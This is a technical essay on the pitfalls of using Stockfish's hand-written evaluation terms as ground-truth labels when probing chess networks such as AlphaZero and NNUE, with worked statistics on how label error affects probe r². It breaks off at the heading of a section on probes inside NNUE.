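Since Stockfish 16, search scores have also included values of about 200 pawns, which the engine reports when it reaches a position that its endgame database lists as won. According to the FAQ, 199.50 means the engine has found a forced way to reach such a position in 25 moves. A probe that predicts +5 there has a squared error of about 38,000, equal to the total from 38,000 positions with an error of one pawn each. Researchers therefore have to remove or cap these values before calculating r².

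### Why the AlphaZero study used Stockfish 8

McGrath and colleagues published their study in 2021, when newer Stockfish releases with the complete hand-written evaluation were already available. They say they chose Stockfish 8 deliberately so they could relate their findings to observations in an earlier publication.

This is a good reason to keep the version fixed, but it has no bearing on whether Stockfish 8 measures king safety or threats better than another version. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their choice of ground truth arbitrary. The choice matters more for a claim about how well AlphaZero represents threats than for their comparisons between layers and training steps, which used the same labels throughout.

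No published work appears to measure how much probe results change with the Stockfish version. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since the network's activations would stay the same and only the labels and probes would change. Researchers could start without a network, by computing each term in several versions and checking how closely the values agree. If the versions agreed almost perfectly on mobility, the choice of version would matter little for that term. Poor agreement on passed pawns would be a reason to report results for more than one version.

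### What "Stockfish evaluation" means in a 2026 paper

"Stockfish evaluation" can now refer to the hand-written total from an old version, the output of NNUE, a mixture of the two, or the result of a search. The University of Vermont course page presents the hand-written middlegame sum as part of Stockfish's evaluation function, although current releases no longer contain it. The names of the old terms are also still used for concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) measures how strongly each layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero, favours concepts such as king safety and threats. Anyone who measures those concepts with Stockfish's code has to choose among several formulas with the same names.

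To make such labels reproducible, a paper has to state:

- **The version and build.** A release number is enough for an official release. For a development version, authors should give the exact commit, the identifier of that state of the source code.
- **The network file and options.** In Stockfish 12, the program may contain the NNUE file or load it separately, depending on how it was compiled. The "Use NNUE" option decides whether the network runs at all, and the option for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, adds a penalty for some bishops in the corner.
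- **The term and its form.** "Threats" could be the value for one side or the difference between the two, at the middlegame, endgame or blended stage, with or without the scale factor.
- **The unit and point of view.** The printout gives scores from White's side. The evaluation function returns them from the side to move, so the sign is reversed whenever it is Black's turn.
- **The treatment of special positions.** This includes checks, skipped terms and the counter for moves without a capture or pawn move.
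- **The search settings, if there was a search.** The depth or time limit matters, as does access to an endgame database.

The safest course is to publish the labels along with the positions, so that other researchers can train new probes on the same numbers even if they can no longer compile the old engine.

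## How label error changes a probe's score: the statistics

Errors in a Stockfish label can lower a probe's r², but they can also raise it. The effect depends on how the errors relate to the network's activations. To see why, write the label c as

c = k + e

where k is the chess concept and e is the label error. Nobody can observe k and e separately for king safety, but the formula still shows what different kinds of error would do. If a researcher fits a linear probe by least squares, its weights for c are the sum of the weights it would get for k and the weights it would get for e. Training on the label therefore produces a probe for the concept plus a probe for the error. This is only approximate for McGrath and colleagues' probes, because they added a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

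### Errors that the activations do not reveal

Suppose that e is unrelated to the concept and to every activation. With enough positions, the weights for the error shrink to zero, and the best possible prediction is k. The residuals are then equal to e, so

r² = 1 − Var(e)/Var(c) = Var(k) / (Var(k) + Var(e))

where Var stands for variance. If the error has a third of the concept's variance, r² cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, even if the network represents the concept perfectly.

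Li, Zrimec and colleagues derived this ceiling for normally distributed noise in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) and checked it with simulations. They applied it to a dataset of the temperatures at which enzymes work best. Repeated measurements of the same enzyme had a standard deviation of 7.84 °C, compared with 16.32 °C for the whole dataset, which gives a ceiling of 0.77. An early model's r² of 0.42 was therefore more than half the maximum possible.

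Noise can also make the fitted model worse. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, predicted grip strength and two cognitive scores from brain scans of 550 people, then added random noise to the values they were predicting. The r² fell by about half when reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that isn't noise, dropped from about 0.9 to 0.6. The ceiling on r² alone would account for a drop of a third. The rest may have come from models fitting the noise in their training data.

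Li and colleagues' method needs repeated measurements to estimate the noise. Stockfish returns the same value every time for a given position, so the method would give a ceiling of 1 however poor the label was. An error in a Stockfish term can be unrelated to the activations only in the sense that no weighted sum of the activations predicts it. Errors from small irregularities in the tuned constants may come close to this.

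Unrelated errors lower the measured score but do little harm to a probe trained on plenty of data. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed this with artificial images whose concepts, such as "red" or "striped", they knew exactly. They trained probes on correct labels with 25% random noise, and on labels from two image models, CLIP and DINOv3:

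| Source of labels | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The probes that scored higher on their own labels were much worse at recognising the concepts. The two image models made systematic errors that correlated with the activations, so the probes learned the errors too.

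### Errors that the activations reveal

Game phase can have the same effect on a chess label. Take the earlier example of a rook with two or ten available squares, at a phase of 1 or 0. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common and that a researcher uses the blended value to measure how active the rook is. The best linear probe then scores as follows:

| What the probe can read from the layer | r² |
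|---|---|
| Game phase only | 0.33 |
| Number of available squares only | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.84 |
| Both, and their product | 1.00 |

A layer with no information about the rook's activity still scores an r² of 0.33. If a layer already encodes the number of squares and during training starts to encode the game phase too, r² rises from 0.52 to 0.84, although the layer encodes nothing new about the rook. When one layer or training step scores higher than another on the same labels, some part of the label is easier to predict, but that part may not be the concept.

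In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can do on correlated features alone. They trained ordinary probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the activations of an image network. For each kind, they collected images that the probe had wrongly marked as containing the object, and trained a second probe with those images in place of real examples. The second probes reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

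These probes had only 100 training images each, but more data would not remove a correlation that also holds in the test set. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on artificial text in which the network did not represent the probed concept at all. The probe scored about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, and its accuracy rose as the correlation between the two increased. In chess, the pieces left on the board correlate with almost everything else, so this problem is hard to avoid.

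### Labels that are curved functions of the concept

An accurate label can also produce a low score. Stockfish ignores a small king-danger count and squares a larger one, so the penalty is a curved function of the danger. As a simplified illustration, suppose that a network encodes a quantity x linearly, that x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 over the test positions, and that the label y is x² when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

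- the mean of x is 0 and its variance is 1/3
- the mean of y is ½∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6
- the variance of y is ½∫₀¹ x⁴ dx − (1/6)² = 1/10 − 1/36 = 13/180
- the covariance of x and y is ½∫₀¹ x³ dx = 1/8.

For the best straight line, r² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

r² = (1/8)² / (1/3 × 13/180) ≈ 0.65

The probe fails to explain about a third of the label's variance, even though the network has all the information needed to compute the label exactly. This figure was calculated from an invented label, not measured on any chess network.

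The score also depends on which positions the researcher tests, even when the network and the label stay the same. If x runs only from −1 to 0.5, because the sample contains few strong attacks, r² falls to 0.47. If x runs from 0 to 1, it rises to 0.94.

Experiments with the board game Othello show a similar effect in a real network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a network learned to produce legal moves, and probes predicted whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Linear probes did poorly and non-linear ones did better. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) attributes this to the network encoding each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour then depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot express. In *Linear Latent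 World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes were about 75% accurate at every layer with black and white labels, and up to 99.5% accurate with "mine" and "yours" labels.

Even the 75% may be weak evidence about the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison and adds a baseline, the accuracy achievable by knowing where the players placed their discs but not which discs later changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored below this baseline, so its result was not evidence that the network tracked the colour changes.

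A non-linear probe can help show why a linear one failed. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studied probes for social bias in language models and found that a curved representation limits only linear probes, while a large share of inputs with no information about the label limits every probe. If a small neural network predicts a chess label much better than a linear probe does, curvature is a likely explanation. But the success of a more powerful probe is weaker evidence about what the chess network itself has computed.

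### How each engine choice affects the score

A high r² therefore doesn't prove that the network represents the concept, and a low one doesn't prove that the concept is missing. Stockfish's design affects the score in both directions:

| Choice in the engine | Likely effect on r² | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Material includes bonuses for the pieces' squares | Up, in layers that still encode the squares | The probe can predict the bonuses as well as the material |
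| Middlegame and endgame values are blended | Up or down | Knowing the phase helps, but a linear probe cannot multiply it by activity |
| King safety uses a cut-off and a square | Down | The label is a curved function of its ingredients |
| The code skips terms in lopsided positions | Down | The label is zero however active the pieces are |
| One row combines several ideas, as Threats does | Up or down | The probe may predict some ingredients and miss others |
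| The total ignores captures about to happen | Down | A network that takes the capture into account will disagree with the label |
| Tuning leaves irregular constants | Slightly down | The irregularities may not follow any activation |

Suppose that the code skips mobility in 5% of positions, that these positions are otherwise typical, and that the average mobility difference is zero. A probe that cannot identify the skipped positions then has a maximum r² of 0.95. In practice, this maximum could be lower if the skipped positions would otherwise have had extreme mobility scores.

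### Remedies and their limits

A researcher can probe the raw ingredients of a term instead of the term itself. In the curved example, a probe for x would score 1, compared with 0.65 for the label. Stockfish's printout doesn't list the ingredients of king safety, such as safe checks, so the researcher has to change the code to record them. The researcher can then put the probe's predictions into Stockfish's formula. If the result matches the label well, the shape of the formula explains much of the original low score. McGrath and colleagues did something similar for threats, using separate labels for specific ones such as a possible queen capture. The drawback is that a network can encode attacked squares without representing how dangerous the attack is.

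**Fitting separate probes within narrow bands of game phase** leaves blending little room to change the label, but r² can fall simply because the labels vary less within a band. In the rook example, a typical error of 10 units gives an r² of 0.97 over all four combinations, but only 0.74 if the phase is always 1. Researchers should therefore also report the average error in units. Narrow bands also leave fewer positions for each probe. Ten equal bands would divide McGrath and colleagues' 100,000 training positions into groups of 10,000, fewer than the 16,384 activations in a layer.

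A cheaper control is to fit a probe that has only the phase and the piece counts, and use its score as a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the rook example, the baseline from phase alone is 0.33, so a score of 0.84 closes about three quarters of the gap.

**Keeping only quiet positions** removes many errors about material, but it also changes the mix of positions, which can move r² in either direction, as the calculation with fewer strong attacks showed. A probe fitted on quiet positions may also fail on other positions. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests, probes trained on images very different in style from the images of interest were 98% accurate on the training style but only 77% accurate on the images of interest.

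Researchers could estimate the ceiling without knowing the true values by comparing labels from several Stockfish versions. If the versions made independent errors, the covariance between their labels would equal the variance of the concept. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a related method for data with at least three imperfect labels per item. The method is designed for categories, so a researcher would have to sort king-safety scores into groups such as "safe" and "exposed" to use it directly.

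Stockfish versions share much of their code, and therefore many of their errors, so two versions may agree only because both inherited the same mistake. Suppose the concept has a variance of 3, an error common to two versions has a variance of 1, and each version adds an independent error with a variance of 0.2. The two versions' labels then have a correlation of 4/4.2, or 0.95, but the concept accounts for only 3/4.2, or 71%, of each label's variance. Disagreement between versions still reveals a problem, but an engine with an independently written evaluation would make a better comparison.

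**Inspecting the residuals** can be useful. McGrath and colleagues, for example, found queen captures among their largest residuals. Researchers can also plot residuals against the game phase or a single ingredient. In the curved example, the best line is 1/6 + 3x/8. It gives −0.21 at x = −1, 0.17 at x = 0 and 0.54 at x = 1, where the labels are 0, 0 and 1. The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which suggests a curved label rather than missing information.

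If a probe has learned to predict an error in its labels, that error will not show up in the residuals, because the prediction and the label are wrong by the same amount. For material, a researcher can test for this by subtracting a plain piece count from Stockfish's Material row and training a second probe on the difference, which is mostly square bonuses. A high score for the second probe would show that part of the first probe's score came from where the pieces stood. The same test is not possible for king safety, because there is no agreed value to subtract.

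## Probing AlphaZero with Stockfish 8's terms

McGrath and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero in November 2021, and a journal published a revised version a year later. The study established the practice of using Stockfish's terms as ready-made chess concepts. Sandmann and colleagues took their concepts from Stockfish 8 because the AlphaZero study had done so. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes positions with ten of Stockfish's middlegame values and explains mobility as the number of legal squares available to the pieces, which isn't quite what the code counts.

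### Positions, labels and probes

The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed labels and activations for every position. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions to fit each numerical probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. Using human games let them probe every stage of AlphaZero's training on the same positions. AlphaZero's own games would have changed as it improved, so a rise in r² could have come from the positions instead of the network.

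"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" split its data by position rather than by game, so an average test position has about one training position from the same game. The two may share a pawn structure, which could make the test slightly too easy. The effect is probably small, because a probe that uses few activations can hardly memorise individual games.

The labels were 93 values from Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves. Many of the custom concepts follow directly from the rules or from a simple count, such as whether the player to move is in check, whether a player has both bishops, and whether a pawn is pinned to its king. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

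With 16,384 activations per block, an unrestricted probe could easily fit accidents in its training data. The researchers therefore chose the weights w and the constant b to make the following quantity small:

(1/N) Σ(c − ĉ)² + λ(Σ|w| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error over N positions. The second part penalizes every nonzero weight, so the probe sets most weights to zero and keeps only those that reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. For numerical labels, the researchers tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept whichever did best on the positions set aside for choosing λ.

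They fitted a separate probe for each of the 209 labels to the network's input and to each of its 20 blocks, which makes 209 × 21 = 4,389 probes for one stage of training. They repeated this for many checkpoints, copies of the network saved during a run of one million training steps. Each label therefore has a grid of scores, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other.

### What the controls rule out

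The grids include scores from the raw input and the untrained network as controls. If a label scores low in both and high in the trained network, McGrath and colleagues conclude that training has changed how the network processes information relevant to the concept. As a third control, they replaced the labels with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

The input control is weaker than it looks, because the penalty on weights applies there too. The input has a separate entry for each kind of piece on each square, so a weighted sum can give the exact difference between the two players' piece counts, but it needs about 600 non-zero weights. McGrath and colleagues could predict each player's material from the input, but they could predict the difference only from the trained network, and better from its deeper layers. They attribute this to the penalty, which lets a probe use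 only a limited part of the input.

A rising r² can therefore mean that the network has gathered information into fewer activations without computing anything beyond what a weighted sum of the input could supply. Training still causes this change, and it may be useful, but it is simpler than learning to compute a king's safety from the positions of the pieces.

### The main results

The clearest success was the total score. Its r² stayed very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten blocks. The following patterns come from well-trained networks:

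| Label | Source | Score from the input to block 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | Above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Relatively low, with an early peak and then a fall |
| Material | Stockfish 8 | Early peak, then a fall |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8 | Early peak, then a fall |
| Difference in piece counts | Custom | Rises with depth |
| The player to move can capture the opponent's queen | Custom | High, after a rise over the early blocks |
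| The opponent could give checkmate in one move | Custom | High, and rises throughout the network |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Custom | Low even at its peak |

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is half the label's standard deviation. That is a good result for a sparse linear probe, but material makes up much of Stockfish's total, so part of the 0.75 must come from the difference in piece counts. The input control cannot show how large that part is, because a sparse probe on the input fails even to compare the piece counts. An ordinary regression of the total on the piece counts alone would be a better baseline.

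Low scores were most common for concepts about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the penalty may lower these scores more because pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a probe needs more weights to track them. A low score for pawn structure is therefore poor evidence that AlphaZero ignores it.

Many scores began to rise around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, they typically rose quickly over the first ten blocks and then levelled off or fell. A second training run from different random parameters produced similar grids. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features missing from their list of concepts. They also looked for patterns in the activations without using labels, but could not explain most of those they found in later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer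 in AlphaZero*, a follow-up study, says that analysing a machine's knowledge only through human knowledge is a bias, since it limits what people can discover.

### Why some scores fall with depth

Stockfish's material, imbalance and threats scores became harder to predict in the later blocks. McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may use the information in calculations and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The penalty on the probe's weights allows a third possibility, that the information remains linear but is spread over more activations.

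Each block adds its output to its input, so information from an early block reaches the end of the network unless later blocks cancel it or obscure it with other signals. A sharp fall in r² means that later blocks have cancelled or obscured the information, at least enough that a sparse probe can no longer recover it well.

AlphaZero plausibly discards information about imbalance. The researchers could not predict this term from the final block, and it added almost nothing when they used Stockfish's terms to predict AlphaZero's evaluation.

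Material needs a different explanation, because it was strongly related to AlphaZero's evaluation. The custom label for the difference in piece counts also became easier to predict in deeper blocks, while Stockfish's material score became harder. The later blocks probably keep the balance of pieces in an accessible form, but not the square bonuses that Stockfish adds to it. Probing those bonuses separately, as the previous section suggested, would test this.

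McGrath and colleagues call the Stockfish label a "piece count difference" in one passage, though they explain elsewhere that it also includes position-specific terms. A reader who took the name literally would conclude that AlphaZero's later layers represent material less well, but the results for the custom label suggest otherwise.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also found that human concepts become harder to detect in a network's deeper layers. It took its concepts from a set of chess test positions instead of Stockfish's terms, and found the same pattern with three kinds of probe, including a small neural network. Such declines are therefore less likely to come only from errors in Stockfish's labels or the limits of linear probes. But the paper studied a different type of network, so its result is not conclusive for AlphaZero.

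### Threats

The threats score was low, although the researchers could predict well whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over many activations, when the penalty discourages a probe from using many. Because the probes for these two threats scored well, they think the second explanation is at least partly right.

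A difference in valuation cannot lower r² by itself. A linear probe chooses its own weights, so if a layer encodes each kind of threat separately, the probe can apply Stockfish's valuation no matter how AlphaZero uses the information. The score suffers only where the network has already combined the threats. Suppose that a and b are two unrelated kinds of threat that vary equally, and that Stockfish's label is a + b. A layer that encodes a and b separately allows an r² of 1. If the layer instead encodes only 5a + b, because the first kind matters five times as much for AlphaZero's results, the best possible r² is

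(5 + 1)² / (2 × 26) ≈ 0.69

This would fit the fall with depth, since the early blocks could detect the threats and the later ones combine them. It would also fit a change that McGrath and colleagues note over time, in which the correlation between Stockfish's threats score and AlphaZero's representation rose during training and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. Such a fall would occur if the network had learned to value threats better than Stockfish's formula does, or if it had only spread the same information more widely.

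How much the penalty costs depends on two things, the number of activations that share the information and the size of the label's variation. Suppose that n independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, contribute equally to a label with a standard deviation of s. The penalty reduces each weight by λ/2, and as long as this doesn't reduce the weights to zero,

r² = 1 − nλ² / (4s²)

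With the smallest λ in the study, 0.003, and labels measured in pawns, the formula gives these values:

| Activations that share the information | r² if s is 0.2 pawns | r² if s is 2 pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

In every row, an unpenalised linear probe with enough positions would score 1. The total varies much more across positions than threats do, so the same penalty could leave the total's score almost intact while sharply lowering the score for threats. The study's formula applies the penalty to the label values directly. Dividing each label by its standard deviation first would have removed this disadvantage, but the penalty would still lower the score for information spread over many activations.

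*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) offers some indirect support for distributed coding. It describes features at several layers of a chess network that carry information about a bishop's control of squares. But that network is a transformer, unlike AlphaZero's, and information spread across layers is not necessarily spread over many activations within one layer.

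The contrast between the threats term and the particular threats also depends on how the researchers scored them. For yes-or-no labels, they replaced r² with twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. They say that this allows a direct comparison with numerical labels. Both scales give 1 for perfect answers, but they differ below that. If a probe is right in 90% of positions, its score is 0.8. The same answers have an average squared error of 0.1 and the labels have a variance of 0.25, so r² is 0.6. At 75% accuracy, the study's score is 0.5 and r² is 0. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the change of scale.

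Even so, the accurate probes show that AlphaZero's activations contain information about some immediate threats. The mate label is especially informative because it concerns the opponent's next move, which the network must take into account without search. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) cites the study as showing that "attacks" in general are linearly represented. The results support this claim much better for a capturable queen or a threatened mate than for Stockfish's threats term.

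Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated this part of the work in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. AlphaZero's network isn't public, so they used a 20-block Leela Chess Zero network with nearly the same design. They fitted probes at 12 stages of its training and found results strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. Their eight concepts included check, doubled pawns, queen captures and mate threats, but none of Stockfish's numerical terms. The replication therefore strengthens the results for rule-defined concepts but doesn't test the low threats score.

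Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by first refitting the threats probe on the same activations with a weaker penalty. A large improvement would suggest distributed coding. If the score stayed low, they could fit a separate probe to each kind of attack in Stockfish's formula. If all of these probes worked, that would suggest the problem is how the formula combines the attacks. Any that failed would show which information is missing.

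### Queens in the largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for the total score was most wrong. They used block 10 of the network after one million training steps, where the probe was most accurate, and selected positions with squared errors above the 99.95th percentile, or about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. These include the 12 positions mentioned earlier, where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did and White could take Black's queen.

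In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues add that White would be recapturing the queen as part of an exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen on d1, where a white rook can take back. Stockfish's static evaluation puts White a queen behind, or about 12 pawns, but material is level again after the recapture. A prediction near zero therefore misses the label by about 12 pawns, even though it is a good judgement of the position.

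The researchers hypothesise that the difference comes from search. Stockfish can leave the recapture to its quiescence search, but AlphaZero has none. Its tree search can stop in the middle of an exchange and rely on the network's estimate at that point, so training favours a network that takes the recapture into account. The researchers' accurate probe for queen captures supports this hypothesis by showing that the necessary information is available.

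They also mapped the activations at this block with t-SNE, which places positions close together if their activations are similar. The positions with large errors formed clusters, so the errors weren't random, but this is weaker evidence that the network looks ahead. In the middle of a queen exchange, one side has a queen and the other doesn't, and positions with such an unusual set of pieces might cluster even if the network doesn't look ahead. AlphaZero's input also includes the preceding positions, which show that a queen has just been captured.

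A more direct test would replace Stockfish's static evaluation with the result of its quiescence search and refit the probe. If the researchers are right, most of these extreme errors should disappear.

These positions account for only a small part of the probe's overall error. Suppose that each of the 12 has an error of 12 pawns, and that the average squared error in the rest of the test set is 1. The 12 positions then account for 1,728 of about 31,700 units of squared error, or a little over 5%. Leaving them out would raise an r² of 0.75 to about 0.76. Less dramatic captures, such as half-finished exchanges of rooks or knights, may account for more of the error, but selecting only extreme cases cannot show how much.

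McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe's errors may have no chess meaning. The errors may be noise, the activations may lack the information, or the penalty may have made the probe worse than necessary. For a simple, objective concept, such as whether opposing rooks or queens occupy the same open file, they consider at least one of these explanations very likely. They look for a "difference of opinion" between AlphaZero and Stockfish only where a concept involves judgement, and they expect such a difference to leave a consistent pattern in the errors. The queen captures show such a pattern, but they are little help in interpreting the thousands of smaller errors in the same test set.

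### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from the terms

To see which concepts are related to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, the researchers reversed the direction of the analysis. They took the expected result v that the network puts out and predicted it from the labels:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as v. It also makes an extra pawn count for less when one side is already winning. With invented weights of 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, being a pawn ahead predicts a result of 0.20. Being a queen ahead predicts 0.95, and a further pawn raises this only to 0.96.

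McGrath and colleagues first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one difference was not zero. They divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. After 128,000 training steps, the results were close to the values players commonly use. This is some of the firmest evidence in the study because it involves no Stockfish label and players broadly agree on what the pieces are worth.

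The second regression used six of Stockfish's blended values: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each by its standard deviation so that a large weight would not merely reflect a small unit. They repeated the regression for three training runs, with three samples of positions for each. The weights developed as follows:

| Training steps | Weights |
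|---|---|
| 0 | None differs significantly from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space become significant |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility become significant |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially |

Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon returned to about zero. The order in which the terms gained weight seems reasonable to a chess player, since beginners also learn piece values before they learn to judge king safety. The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret because the six labels overlap.

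Take two labels with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ between them. In an ordinary least-squares regression without the tanh, the weight of the first is

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two labels with the network's evaluation. Suppose that mobility has a correlation of 0.50 with the evaluation, space has one of 0.45, and the correlation between mobility and space is 0.8. Mobility then gets a weight of 0.39 and space gets 0.14. If the correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 changed places, so would the weights. A difference of 0.05 is enough to make either concept look almost three times as important as the other.

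The study's error bars cover variation between training runs and between samples of positions, so they would show whether the weights vary by chance. They cannot show how the weights depend on Stockfish's definitions, because every run used the same Stockfish 8 labels. That dependence can be large. In the earlier example of two invented weightings, moving the value of restricted squares from threats to mobility made the mobility label two and a half times as large and hardly changed the total. If AlphaZero's evaluation followed that total, the standardised weight for mobility would also be about two and a half times as large, even though the network was the same.

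Overlap may also help explain why space appeared so early. In Stockfish 12, a side with more pieces tends to get a higher space score. If the same was true of Stockfish 8, part of the early weight for space could reflect material. The regression includes a material label, but that label also includes square bonuses, so it may not fully account for the effect of piece counts, and some of that effect may show up in the weight for space.

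Concepts left out of the regression cause a similar problem. Passed pawns and pawn structure can decide a game, but neither is among the six labels. If AlphaZero values far-advanced passed pawns, and these often occur together with high mobility, the weight for mobility will include some of their value. The near-zero weight for imbalance means only that imbalance adds almost nothing to a prediction that already includes material and the other four terms.

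McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept-based methods like this one show correlation, not causation. A positive weight for king safety means that AlphaZero tends to evaluate positions more highly when Stockfish's king-safety score is better and the other five scores stay the same. It doesn't show that the network performs any calculation resembling Stockfish's. To test this, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see how v changes.

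Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, provided some support for this timing that doesn't depend on Stockfish. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, while the version at 32,000, which won all 100 of their games, had a solid grasp of it. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, when the king-safety weight was growing, was in the understanding of king safety. This is one expert's impression, and he also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger in every other respect. But he was judging which attacks worked on the board, which is closer to what players mean by king safety than Stockfish 8's formula is.

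## Stockfish's hand-written evaluation against its own neural network

When AlphaZero's network differs from Stockfish's king-safety term, the cause may be the term itself or the different search the network is used with. Stockfish's own network, NNUE, allows a cleaner comparison, because for several versions the engine contained both NNUE and the hand-written evaluation and used the same search with either. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the two in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023).

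They used Stockfish 14.1 and 100,000 random positions from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero generated. For each position they computed the hand-written static evaluation, the neural network's static evaluation, and the thirteen hand-written terms. They took each term's blended value, as in McGrath and colleagues' `ph` labels, so the effects of game phase apply here too.

### How well the terms predict NNUE's score

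The researchers fitted each evaluation as a weighted sum of the thirteen terms. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), gives an r² of 0.999 for the hand-written evaluation and 0.497 for NNUE. The 0.999 is a check on the labels, since the hand-written score is almost exactly the sum of its terms. The hand-written score therefore cannot predict NNUE's score better than the best weighted sum does, so the correlation between the two evaluations on these positions is at most √0.497, or about 0.70.

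The two evaluations can agree about who is better even when their scores differ enough to lower the r². Suppose the hand-written evaluation gives White +4 in one position and +12 in another, while NNUE gives +4 and +7. White is winning both positions according to both evaluations, but the difference between +12 and +7 adds a large squared error. Positions in the middle of an exchange may also lower the r², and the paper doesn't mention removing them.

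Pálsson and Björnsson estimated Shapley values to find out which terms matter most. A term's Shapley value is the average rise in r² when that term is added to the regression, over all possible orders of adding the terms. Suppose material alone gives an r² of 0.5, mobility alone gives 0.2, and both together give 0.6. Material adds 0.5 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Mobility's is 0.15, and the two values add up to the combined r² of 0.6.

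The last column of this table divides each NNUE value by the sum of all thirteen:

| Term | Hand-written | NNUE | NNUE, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.550 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
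| The other six terms | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full regression. The hand-written column correctly adds up to 1.000, but the NNUE column adds up to 0.749 instead of 0.497. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so comparisons between the two columns are less certain than comparisons within one.

The result for king safety holds despite this problem, because even as a share of the total, king safety's value for NNUE is less than a third of its value for the hand-written evaluation. The paper's conclusion that NNUE puts less weight on material is weaker, because material's share is nearly the same in both. A separate regression on piece counts gives that conclusion slight support. Both evaluations came close to the customary piece values, but NNUE's were slightly lower and the hand-written ones slightly higher, especially for the queen.

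Pálsson calls Winnable and passed pawns dynamic concepts and concludes that they matter relatively more to NNUE. This is plausible for passed pawns, since the term measures how likely a pawn is to promote. Winnable is harder to interpret because Stockfish computes it partly from the rest of the score. In an endgame that the code considers easy to win, the adjustment favours the side that is already ahead. A high Shapley value for Winnable may therefore mean only that both evaluations agree on which side is ahead. In the regression with all thirteen terms, Winnable had a smaller weight for NNUE than for the hand-written evaluation.

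### Probes inside NNUE

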